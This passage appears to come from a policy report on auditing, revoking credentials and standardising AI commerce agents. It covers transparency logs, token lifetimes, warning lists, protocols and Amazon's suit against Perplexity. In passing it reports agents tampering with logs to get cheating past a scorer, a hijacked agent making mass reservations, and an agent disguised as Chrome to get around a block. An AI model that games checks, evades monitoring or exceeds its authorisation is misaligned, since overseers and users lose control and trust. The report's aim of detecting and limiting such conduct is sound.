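Changing record 1 changes h₁ and therefore every later value. But the deployer can recalculate the whole chain after an edit, so it also has to send fingerprints to an outside service as it adds records, and the service returns a signed receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz call this service a transparency log, and want deployers to register consequential actions before the records leave their systems. Such logs usually arrange the fingerprints in a tree, where each level has half as many branches as the one below. About 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a record belongs to a log of a million entries, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

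A receipt proves that a record existed in a certain form at a certain time, but not that the record was true when the deployer filed it. The airline's own record helps here because it describes the order the airline received, not the agent's report of it. The agent should also be unable to change the log. Greenblatt writes that in the July incident, agents tried to tamper with logs while attempting to get their cheating past the scorer.

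Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if the airline refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. It also works only after the fact, because they leave real-time enforcement out of scope. The records could help the user get a refund for the business-class ticket, but they wouldn't stop the agent from buying it.

### The AUDIT session

This works across companies only if they all record the same things in the same way. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group to write a standard for these records. The IETF (2026) declined the request on 6 July. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati had pointed to considerable overlap with existing groups, including those for OAuth and for the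 identity of running software, though this may not be why the IETF declined.

The session took place at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November. It was a "birds of a feather" session, where engineers find out whether a problem is clear enough and interests enough people to justify a working group. The IETF's agenda allotted 90 minutes and excluded presentations of finished solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes to explain the architecture, including how auditing differs from logging. Three speakers then had five minutes each on use cases, one of them about ordinary users, and half an hour went to an open discussion of what the group should cover. The outcome is not known, so the draft remains a proposal by two individuals, and it expires in March 2027 unless they renew it.

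A working group would face difficult questions, including one from Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal. He asked how to trace a chain in which one step uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. Such steps are common. For example, an agent that clicks through a website while the traveller is logged in uses the traveller's cookie, which contains nothing about the agent, so the chain cannot be traced through the step where the agent acts.

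### Ways to withdraw a credential

If someone does notice the 1,500 reservations, each party can withdraw only what it issued. The identity provider can cancel the agent's token, Visa can remove the agent from its programme, and the register can suspend the agent's number, but none of these steps triggers the others. The agent also keeps running after all three. Other companies then have a reason to refuse it, but only if they learn that its credentials were withdrawn.

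The most direct method is an online check, in which the airline asks the identity provider whether the token is still valid each time the agent makes a request. A withdrawal takes effect at once, but every request must wait for an answer, and the provider learns which sites the traveller's agent uses and when. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, ran a comparable service for browsers and answered about 340 billion queries a month in early 2025. It closed the service that August, mainly because the queries could reveal who was visiting which website.

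A status list avoids most of the privacy problem. The provider gives every token a position in a long row of bits, where 0 means valid and 1 means withdrawn, then signs and publishes the whole row. The airline downloads the list and looks up the position itself, so the provider can't tell which token the airline is checking. A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits per token, the provider can also mark a token as suspended and later restore it. But an airline that downloads the list once an hour may accept a token for almost an hour after the provider withdraws it.

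The provider can also send notices itself. The OpenID Foundation completed a standard for this, the Shared Signals Framework, in 2025. A notice arrives within seconds, but only at sites that have arranged to receive it. A foreign airline that the traveller has never used probably hasn't made that arrangement.

Finally, the provider can issue tokens that expire quickly and stop renewing them when something goes wrong. The airline can check the expiry time itself, without a list of revoked tokens or an extra query. Short lifetimes are therefore attractive on the open web, where the two companies may have no other connection.

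### What an agent can do before its token expires

If nobody checks whether a token has been withdrawn, it works until it expires. An agent that takes r actions a second can take at most r × L more actions, where L is the token's remaining lifetime in seconds. At two actions a second, a token with 15 minutes left allows up to 2 × 900 = 1,800 more actions, and one with 24 hours left allows up to 2 × 86,400 = 172,800.

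| Token lifetime | Most actions after withdrawal | Renewals per agent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 1,440 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 96 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 24 |
| 24 hours | 172,800 | 1 |

These figures are worst cases. If the withdrawal comes at a random point in the token's life, the agent takes half as many actions on average. What the agent does also matters more than how many times it does it, since 1,800 payments would do far more harm than 1,800 fare searches.

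Even a token that expires after 15 minutes would not have stopped the seat reservations, because at two a second the agent takes only twelve and a half minutes to make all 1,500.

Shorter token lifetimes mean more work for the provider. For 100,000 agents running all day, 15-minute tokens require about 111 renewals a second and one-minute tokens about 1,700. Modern servers can handle that, so the bigger problem is dependence on the provider. If its service failed for ten minutes and agents renewed their tokens only when the old ones ran out, about two thirds of the agents with 15-minute tokens would stop working, compared with fewer than 1% of those with 24-hour tokens. Agents could renew early to leave a margin, but the provider would then have to handle more renewals. A token may also expire during a booking, after the airline has held the seat but before it has taken payment.

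A shorter token lifetime can't make up for slow detection either. If it takes four hours to notice the problem, the agent has already taken 28,800 actions, and a 15-minute token allows up to 1,800 more, for a total of 30,600. Cutting the lifetime to one minute would reduce that total by only about 5%, while noticing the problem an hour earlier would reduce it by 24%.

For the flight agent, a sensible compromise would be to let sites accept a 15-minute token for searches but require an online check before a reservation or payment. The agent may search thousands of times but buys only once, so the provider would receive few queries and see only a small part of the traveller's activity.

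### Sub-agents after the parent loses its credential

In one of Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records, an agent gives a sub-agent permission at 10:01 to send emails until 10:30. If the user withdraws the agent's credential at 10:05 and nothing else happens, the sub-agent can keep sending emails for another 25 minutes, or 3,000 emails at a rate of two a second.

Whether the withdrawal also applies to the sub-agent depends on how the sub-agent got its token. With OAuth Token Exchange, the provider issued both tokens and can cancel them together if it recorded the link between them. The standard leaves this to each provider. If the agent instead made the sub-agent's token by adding restrictions to its own macaroon, the new token still contains the original's identifier. An airline that finds the original listed as withdrawn on a status list can therefore refuse every token made from it, even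 though the provider doesn't know how many there are.

Neither method works well once another company is involved. If the travel company's agent has booked a hotel with the company's own credentials, cancelling the traveller's token doesn't affect the booking. The technical draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that each handover should only narrow an agent's authority, but a company that receives the request often can't verify this and has to trust the policy of whoever issued the token. The company would also have to trust that issuer to pass on a withdrawal.

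Stopping every sub-agent at once can also do damage, because one may have cancelled the traveller's old hotel room but not yet booked the new one. A provider could refuse all new purchases immediately but let sub-agents view and cancel existing bookings for another hour. Hijacked sub-agents should lose that permission too, because an attacker could use it to cancel the whole trip.

### Incident reports and shared warnings

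When one site blocks the flight agent, the other 499 sites remain as exposed as before. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, therefore includes incident reporting among the systems that agents need, along with ways to undo an agent's actions.

Existing reporting duties are meant for larger harms. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system generally must report a serious incident, such as serious damage to property, within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The flight agent isn't high-risk under the EU's rules, and its developer probably didn't train a model, so neither law would require a report about the reservations.

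A confidential reporting system for agent incidents could resemble the one NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and controllers report their own mistakes and near misses, NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. Deployers might be similarly willing to describe how a web page hijacked their agent if they couldn't lose their certificate for reporting it. A useful report would include the model version, the tools involved and the text that caused the problem, but not what the traveller had asked for.

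Reports like that take days to write, so they can't stop an attack that lasts twelve and a half minutes. To stop one that short, sites would need a shared warning list that their software can update and read within seconds. Suppose each site reports an agent after three abandoned reservations, and a warning appears on the list once ten sites have reported the same agent. If the agent visits the sites one after another and every site checks the list immediately, the attack ends after 30 reservations, or 15 seconds.

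Platforms could share warnings about agents much as email providers have, since the 1990s, shared lists of addresses that send spam. It is harder to decide whether a warning should name one agent or the whole product. An attacker can get around a warning about one agent by starting another under a new number, but a warning about the product would cut off every customer of the flight agent's developer because one copy visited a malicious web page. It would make sense to name the single agent first, and the product only when many unrelated copies fail in the same way. Each warning should also expire after a day or so unless someone confirms it.

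### What monitoring reveals about users

The records that help to catch a hijacked agent also contain information about its owner. An agent that takes two actions a second produces 172,800 records a day. Flanagan, who attended the November meetings, worries mainly that services will be able to link a person's activities across different parts of their life, even if each service meant only to identify software.

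The shared trace number makes such connections easy. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that anyone who receives the number and the chain of earlier participants can learn who was involved, how they were connected and roughly how large the task was. For example, a hotel could learn that the request came through a medical travel agency. Companies already use similar tracing data from their own systems to profile accounts.

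The draft offers several remedies. The log can store just a fingerprint of a conversation while the deployer keeps the text. Each site can receive a different number, or a number encrypted so that only an auditor can read it, and a company can hide the earlier part of the chain before it passes a request on. A fingerprint still shows that an interaction took place at a particular time. Every remedy also makes fast detection harder, because sites that see different numbers for the same agent can't tell that it is the same one. For the warning list to work, a trusted party would have to match the numbers, and that party could also track the agent across the web.

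For the flight purchase, the deployer could keep the full text until the trip is over and the time for disputes has passed, then delete it. Permanent records of every search seem hard to justify. They are easier to justify for an agent that can move a company's money, because auditors have a legitimate interest in every payment and the records are less likely to reveal someone's medical condition.

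### Wrongful suspension and appeals

Automatic monitoring will wrongly flag some honest agents. Suppose 100 agents in a million are harmful, and a monitoring system catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It flags 99 harmful agents and about 1,000 honest ones, so if every flagged agent is suspended, roughly ten out of eleven suspended agents will have done nothing wrong. Requiring reports from several independent sites would reduce the errors, but unusual honest behaviour can look suspicious on every site. For instance, an agent for a disabled traveller may check hundreds of flights for wheelchair access and abandon most of them.

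Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks, and other banks check it before they accept a merchant. Entries stay on the list for five years, and some merchants learn they are listed only when another bank rejects them. An agent developer on a similar list might go out of business long before the entry expired.

European law already gives some users a way to contest a suspension. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they suspend an account. All but the smaller ones must also accept complaints for at least six months afterwards, and may not leave the decisions on those complaints entirely to software. But the Act probably doesn't count an airline that sells only its own tickets as an online platform, or the operator of a warning list who never deals with the public. A traveller whose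 agent they turn away would therefore need a new legal right to object.

An ordinary appeal would also be too slow. The traveller has 24 hours to buy the ticket, so winning a review that takes two weeks would not help. For a single consumer agent, the owner could log in, check what the agent did, and approve a new credential within minutes, if nobody has reported a theft or a payment. An owner whose agent was hijacked but who still controls the login could do the same after removing whatever hijacked it.

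The developer should get a hearing before a whole product is suspended, because thousands of people may depend on that product to pay bills. The operator of the list should tell the developer what the agent is accused of, and have a person review the case within a day or two. Until then, the operator could block only the kind of action that caused the complaints and leave searches and existing bookings alone. Whoever asks for the suspension should have to attach the agent's signed requests, which a competitor can't forge. A competitor could still provoke the agent into bad behaviour and then report it, so the reviewer also needs to see what the website sent to the agent.

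## How rules for agents come to differ between platforms and countries

A second airline may turn the flight agent away even though one booking site has accepted it and it has a valid token, a certificate and no complaints against it. Any of four incompatibilities could be the cause.

| What doesn't match | At the second airline | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | The airline's system can't read the agent's order | Engineers, with a shared protocol or a translation program |
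| Identity credential | The airline can read the order but doesn't accept the traveller's identity provider | The airline and the provider, by agreement |
| Admission rule | The airline knows whose agent it is and doesn't serve agents | The airline |
| Legal duty | The airline wants to sell, but its country's law requires something the agent lacks | A legislature or regulator |

Fixing one of these problems leaves the other three in place. If the agent learns the airline's format, the airline may still not recognise the identity provider. If the airline does recognise it, the airline may have a policy against agents. Even if the airline drops that policy, the law can stop a purchase that every company involved wants to make, as European rules on payment authentication can.

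### What a common format saves

Suppose ten companies make shopping agents and twelve platforms sell things. If every platform has its own format and sign-up procedure, the makers need 10 × 12 = 120 enrolments. With a common format, each maker and each platform connects once, which takes 10 + 12 = 22 connections. An eleventh maker would then need one more connection instead of twelve more enrolments.

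Handa (2026), an engineering director at Google, made this case in September at an event of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards. He argued that one-off connections don't scale and make agents hard to train, since a model has to handle a different system for each shop.

Two formats would achieve most of the reduction in connections that a single format would. Each platform could pick one and each maker could support both, which would take 2 × 10 + 12 = 32 connections. That is 88 fewer than 120, compared with 98 fewer for a single format. Five rival formats would need 62 connections.

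But no format requires a platform to accept an agent. Twelve platforms must still decide whether to accept agents from each of ten makers, which makes 120 decisions, and any of them can be a refusal.

### Five protocols

| Protocol | What it handles | Who started it | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | An agent's connections to tools and data | Anthropic | Moved to a shared foundation in December 2025 |
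| A2A | Messages and tasks between independent agents | Google | Moved to the same foundation in August 2026 |
| AIP | Tools, messages between agents, and identity | Chinese authorities with more than 70 companies | Published as national guidance in June 2026 |
| ACP | Purchases inside a chat with an agent | OpenAI and Stripe | Narrowed to product discovery in March 2026 |
| UCP | The whole shopping process | Google and Shopify, with large retailers | Gained new backers in April 2026 |

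MCP and A2A complement each other. The flight agent could use MCP to query a fare database and A2A to ask a hotel's agent for a room. Both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation began in 2025 with MCP and two other projects, from Block and OpenAI. A2A had more than 150 supporting organisations when it joined, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). MCP and A2A remain separate, but IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, an early competitor of A2A, merged into A2A in 2025.

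China's Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP) overlap with MCP and A2A. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) acknowledges both but finds that they don't fully meet the industry's needs and that no international consensus has formed around them. AIP adds the identity codes and registration that China wants. A developer who sells in China and elsewhere may therefore have to support all three. Companies don't divide neatly by country, though, since Huawei and Lenovo were among 97 new members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in February.

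The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) are more direct rivals. When UCP came out in January 2026, Forrester's *Agentic Commerce’s Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust* described a race between OpenAI and Google for platform advantage. ACP let an agent complete a purchase inside ChatGPT while the shop remained the seller. UCP covers more of the shopping process, including product search and loyalty benefits. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) explains that UCP can run over MCP or A2A and works with Google's payment protocol AP2, so it doesn't compete with those three protocols.

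The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* reports that OpenAI built ACP around ChatGPT's Instant Checkout but soon narrowed it to product discovery. In April, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined UCP's technical council, according to *UCP Wins the Agentic Commerce Governance Layer* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a personal news digest. If that is right, Stripe, one of ACP's two sponsors, now helps to run its rival, and Amazon was helping to shape a shared protocol for shopping agents while fighting in court to keep one of them off its own site.

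### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

That agent is part of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. The agent uses Amazon's ordinary pages, so message formats are not a problem, and the user is already logged in. The dispute is about whether the agent should be allowed on Amazon's site.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to Kaba, Amazon had asked Perplexity in August to identify the agent, then blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

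Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court thought that the user's permission was not enough and that Perplexity also needed Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

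The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. In the judges' view, the agent is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one accessing the site (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals.

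Amazon asked the court to reconsider. A software industry association supported the request, arguing that the ruling creates deep uncertainty about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, but it is only an assessment of who would probably win, and the case went back to the district court.

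Cooley warns that a court could rule differently if the agent company's own servers contacted the website. An agent booking flights from the traveller's browser would be fairly safe, while the same agent running in its developer's data centre might not be, even if the airline received an identical order. This distinction seems a poor basis for a lasting rule, because where the software runs has little to do with whether the traveller authorised the purchase.

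Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's site. LinkedIn lost a similar hacking argument, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement. A shop that enforces its terms against shopping agents may have to act against its own customers, because they accepted the terms. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that people could then face legal trouble just for failing to check whether a site permits their software. He also sees the case for letting Amazon refuse visitors it has clearly said it doesn't want.

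### The platforms' reasons and the agent makers' reply

Security is Amazon's most persuasive reason. Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet with hidden instructions, and a shop can't watch for a hijacked agent that looks like Chrome. The appeal judges weren't convinced by this argument on the evidence they had, and it supports making agents identify themselves more than it supports banning them. The same is true of fraud, because a shop that recognises agents can ask for stronger proof before accepting their payments.

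Agents can also cause a more ordinary problem by sending a website too many requests. If ten sub-agents each check an airline's fares once a minute for 24 hours, they send 14,400 requests for a traveller who will buy at most one ticket. A person searching by hand might look at twenty pages. An airline could reasonably limit the agents' searches or charge for them.

The two sides' interests differ most over advertising. Shops earn money from sponsored products, which an agent may ignore. Amazon argued that it has to filter out agents' ad views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity believes that Amazon mostly wants to protect its advertising income. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputes this and says it fears a "degraded shopping experience". Both motives are plausible. Retail Dive quoted Amazon's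 chief executive, Andy Jassy, complaining that outside agents often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. Amazon later blocked the software that ChatGPT uses to look up pages for its users, according to Modern Retail (2025). The block is unlikely to reduce such errors, because an agent that can't read a shop's current pages is more likely to quote an old price.

Perplexity replies that people may choose their own assistants. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying". The digital rights group EFF adds that a broad reading of the hacking law would help companies cut off tools that compare prices, and comparing prices is much of what the flight agent does.

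Amazon answered that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as online travel agencies do with airlines. Travel is an awkward example because airlines and agencies have fought over this. Ryanair spent years trying to stop agencies from selling its tickets without permission. In 2024, an American jury found that Booking.com had broken the hacking law that Amazon relied on, but a judge overturned the verdict a few months later.

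A user's right to choose an agent is hard to reconcile with a shop's right to refuse it, but both are compatible with a duty to identify the agent. However, identifying an agent currently puts it at a disadvantage. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise its agent and block it. As long as shops use such labels mainly to turn agents away, disguised agents will get access that honest ones are denied.

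Other rules are less absolute. Since 4 March 2026, automated tools used by Amazon's sellers have had to identify themselves and stop when Amazon asks, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*. Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* reports that since 20 February, eBay has banned agents that place orders without human review, while it develops its own shopping agent. An agent that buys without human review would therefore have to work differently on eBay, even if both sides used the same message format and credentials.

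### Who decides which agents count as verified

Many website owners leave these decisions to a company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare, the largest of these companies, serves about a fifth of all websites and keeps a list of automated visitors that it has verified. In August 2025, it removed Perplexity from the list after concluding that Perplexity used software disguised as Chrome to fetch pages from sites that had barred it. Perplexity replied that its software fetched pages only when users asked for them, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

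Later that month, Cloudflare introduced a category for agents that sign their requests. Developers apply to have their agents included, and ChatGPT's agent was among the first members. Critics objected that a private company was in effect issuing permits for the web. Cloudflare could answer that the signature method is an open standard and that its customers can overrule its choices.

Both points are true, but they don't remove the problem. Someone still has to judge whether an agent that signs its requests is benign, and many owners of small websites will never change the setting their provider chose. If Cloudflare refuses the flight agent, the agent could lose access to thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of it, while a refusal by one airline affects only its dealings with that airline. Cloudflare also sells a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers, so it has a commercial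 interest in how sites treat automated visitors.

Such lists are useful because a bakery with a website can't investigate every agent, and a filter that sees traffic across millions of sites will detect attacks the bakery would miss. Competing lists would limit the power of any one company but bring back some of the separate enrolments that a common format was supposed to avoid. With three lists, ten agent makers would have to submit 30 applications in total, and a small developer would have to satisfy three sets of reviewers.

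### China, the United States and the EU

China's standards authority plans to make its standards for agent identity codes mandatory after pilot users have tried them, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The notice gives no date, but SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code that meets Chinese standards. It also expects China to propose its protocols to international standards bodies later.

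It isn't clear what "operating in China" would cover. A developer who sells the flight agent to people in Shanghai would presumably need a code. It is less clear whether one is needed when a traveller in Vienna sends the agent to a Chinese airline's website, and the airline might demand a code to be safe.

The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards for agent identity, such as NIST's guidance and protocols companies write together. This makes it easy to launch an agent, but private companies decide which agents to admit to their platforms, so the rules differ more between American platforms than between states. A developer rejected by a platform usually has no regulator to appeal to.

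The EU regulates AI systems much as it regulates other products. The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, and European standards bodies fill in the technical details. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but a system that conforms to them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The standards took longer than planned, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of this doesn't apply to an agent that buys plane tickets. Its main obstacles in Europe are the rules on payments and personal data.

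Many of these differences add work but don't conflict. A developer can obtain a Chinese code for one market and document the same agent for another. But Anthropic doesn't serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, so such a company would have to rebuild a Claude-based agent on another model, and the earlier test results would no longer apply. A permanent code that every website can read might also conflict with European data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, so the agent might have to show its code in China but hide it in Europe.

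Geopolitechs warns that completely incompatible Chinese and American systems could split AI much as the internet has begun to split. It still expects some agreement to be needed on safety protocols, logging, permissions and risk controls. China's May 2026 guidelines call for active participation in international standards, and Huawei and Lenovo's membership in the Agentic AI Foundation suggests that a complete split is not inevitable.

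### Does fragmentation do harm?

Fragmentation means that developers must enrol, test or build an agent again for each new platform or country. Its costs fall hardest on small companies. Suppose each enrolment costs €2,000 in staff time. Enrolling on twelve platforms would then cost €24,000, which is about a quarter of a cent per customer for a company with ten million customers and €240 per customer for a start-up with a hundred.

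Testing could take even more work. If each of the twelve platforms required its own 3,000 test runs, the developer would have to arrange 36,000, and checking them at ten minutes each would take 6,000 hours. Some of this testing would be useful even if all the platforms had identical rules, because an agent that copes with one checkout page may fail on another.

Unclear rules also cause problems. After Amazon announced its policy for sellers' tools, one seller asked whether it covered software that regularly fetches new orders, and another asked about a service that claims refunds from Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. A large company can ask its lawyers whether a tool is allowed, but a small seller may stop using one that was acceptable.

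Travellers have worse options when their agent can't use every booking site. If the flight agent can search only three of twelve sites, and the cheapest fare is equally likely to be on any of the twelve, the agent will miss it three times out of four. Changing agents is also harder when the new one has to enrol with every site.

But settling on one standard too early can also do harm. In 1990, the US government began to require network protocols called OSI in its purchases, and it dropped the requirement five years later because the simpler internet protocols had become dominant. The protocols for agents are new and have already changed a lot. MCP started without authentication, and OpenAI narrowed ACP within about six months. If a law had required every shop to support ACP's first version, shops would have had to build a checkout that OpenAI soon abandoned.

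Some developers had similar doubts about giving MCP to a foundation. InfoQ (2025) quotes one who thought it far too early for a protocol "barely a year old" and contrasted it with Kubernetes, a system for running software that Google had proved in practice before a foundation took it over. The objection is reasonable, but a legal mandate is much harder to correct than a protocol that a foundation can keep changing and nobody has to use.

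Counting standards groups can also overstate how much their work overlaps. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less overlap between these two bodies than she expected. At the IETF, one group is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, while the group behind Web Bot Auth is working on a way to authenticate the software that reads those statements. A website might use both. At the W3C, engineers are working on WebMCP, which lets a web page offer an agent functions to call instead of buttons to click.

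Flanagan compared only two organisations and doesn't claim to cover the whole field. She names several others that work on AI standards, including ISO, the OpenID Foundation and the Linux Foundation, and duplication may be worse among those. Even if engineers divide the standards work well, a shop can still ban an agent.

The harm therefore depends on what differs. A few competing message formats cause little trouble, as the 32 connections show, and the main projects are already converging. Differences in admission rules are often sensible, because a bank has more to lose from a bad agent than a discussion forum does. They become harmful when a few companies control most access, especially if those companies also sell their own agents. Legal differences can reflect real disagreements about privacy or state control, but they are the hardest to undo. China's plan to try its identity code with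 pilot users first reduces the risk of writing a bad design into law. Once every agent in the country carries the code, correcting a serious mistake in the format would mean changing all of them.

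## How credentials could be made valid across platforms

An airline may turn away an AI agent booking a flight only because the airline does not know the traveller's identity provider. It could investigate that provider, but then it would have to investigate every other provider whose customers want a ticket. A trust framework avoids most of that work because one organisation investigates each provider and all the members use the result.

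Browsers rely on a framework like this for websites, and card networks run their own for payments. Nobody has yet built one for agents that covers identity, testing and losses together.

### The parts of a trust framework

The table lists the participants, apart from the traveller, and suggests when each should pay for a bad purchase.

| Participant | Job | When it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-making body | Sets the formats, checks and penalties | Not for individual purchases |
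| Accreditor | Inspects issuers and certifiers before they join and at intervals afterwards | Rarely, for example if it skipped an inspection |
| Issuer | Checks who is behind the agent and signs its credential | If it gave a credential to an impostor |
| Certifier | Tests the agent and signs the results | If it signed results for tests it never ran |
| Deployer | Runs the agent and keeps its records | If the agent broke a limit that the traveller signed |
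| Relying party | Checks the credential before it sells anything | If it skipped a check that the rules require |
| Dispute body | Compares the signed records and decides who pays | Not for individual purchases |

If the traveller signs for a flight on 14 May and the agent buys a ticket for 15 May, the card networks' contracts don't make the agent provider pay. A framework could cover this case by making deployers agree to its rules before they receive a credential. The dispute body would compare the signed instruction with the signed order and tell the deployer to repay the €380. A deployer that refused would lose its agents' credentials.

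Issuers also need enough money to back their promises. If a thief stole the private key of an issuer with 100,000 customers and bought one €400 ticket in each customer's name, the losses would be €40 million. The framework therefore has to require insurance or capital, and this requirement is probably the one most likely to keep small issuers out.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, held a session on agent identity in 2025. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, participants wanted anyone relying on a credential to have grounds for trusting its issuer as well as the credential itself. They also warned against using the same solution for identity systems inside companies and those on the open web.

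### Who could do what

| | Could do | Cannot do | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity providers | Authenticate the traveller, sign the €400 limit, and withdraw it | Make an airline accept the credential, or show that the agent is reliable | More customers, and fees for credentials |
| Payment networks | Check the amount, reverse a charge, and write loss rules into contracts | Control what an agent does without paying, or see the travel date in an ordinary payment | More card payments and less fraud |
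| Platforms | Limit what agents do on their own sites, explain refusals, and report abuse | See what an agent does elsewhere, or know what the traveller said in a private chat | Customers who use agents, without having to review every agent |
| Regulators | Supervise accreditors, impose duties, and hear appeals | Check each purchase, or easily bind foreign companies | Someone to hold responsible, and records to prove a case |

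Dividing the work among the four seems more realistic than putting any one of them in charge. The payment networks come closest to running a complete framework, since they already admit agents and can move money after a dispute. But they have no power over an agent that cancels a hotel room or reads a medical file. Regulators can cover those cases, but they write rules too slowly to manage a message format that changes every few months.

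### Four ways to join two schemes

Suppose the traveller's identity provider belongs to a European scheme, while the airline is in Singapore and belongs to an Asian one. The agent sends the airline a token with the €400 limit and a certificate from a European laboratory.

If the schemes share only a common format, the airline's software can read the token and find the issuer's name, but it refuses the order because the issuer isn't one it accepts. The format also has to define its terms, or the two sides may disagree about whether €400 includes baggage. ITU describes a possible model in the EU's digital wallet programme, where a sector such as health or education writes a rulebook on how its members share credentials. A travel rulebook could specify whether such amounts include baggage.

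The Asian scheme could also adopt the European scheme's published list of trusted issuers. The airline downloads the list, checks that the European rule-making body signed it, and finds the identity provider's public key there. It can then verify the traveller's permission without ever contacting the provider. If ten providers applied separately to twelve platforms, the platforms would make 120 decisions. A shared list reduces the total to 22, because each provider is reviewed once and each platform decides once whether to use the list.

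However, a mistake in one review now affects all twelve platforms. Suppose each issuer has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others. With ten issuers on the list, the chance of at least one break-in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 issuers, it is about 63%. If any issuer can vouch for any traveller, a thief only has to break into the least secure one. The list should therefore state whom each issuer may vouch for, such as residents of Austria.

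The airline cannot learn from a list of issuers how well the agent works. Under mutual recognition of tests, the Asian scheme would treat the European laboratory's results like those of its own laboratories. This is simple if both schemes have the same requirements. If the European scheme requires 3,000 clean runs and the Asian scheme requires 30,000, accepting a European pass would lower the Asian standard. The Asian scheme could instead count the 3,000 runs towards its own total and require 27,000 more, provided the agent and the test conditions were the same.

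Sharing runs can still save a lot of work. If twelve platforms shared one set of 3,000 runs and each added 300 on its own checkout page, they would need 6,600 runs and 1,100 hours of checking, instead of 36,000 runs and 6,000 hours if each did its own 3,000.

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for products such as smart cards. In 2014, they limited this recognition mostly to basic evaluations and to requirements they had written together. Countries may be similarly reluctant to rely on foreign tests of an agent that moves a lot of money.

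The airline may still have a policy against agents. A law could require it to accept any agent that meets the framework's conditions, or at least to give a reason for refusing. The airline could send the reason as a short code. If the code meant "test results too old", the developer could fix the problem. If it meant "no agents", a competition authority might look into the refusal.

European payment law requires banks to give licensed payment companies access to a customer's account if the customer agrees. Banks may refuse only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to a regulator. A similar rule could require airlines to explain why they refuse an AI agent, which would be a small burden as long as they could keep their fraud checks secret. Requiring airlines to accept agents is harder to justify unless someone else bears the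 losses from those they would have refused.

### Website certificates

All certificate authorities use the same format, so most of the power lies with the companies that edit browsers' lists of accepted authorities, mainly Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

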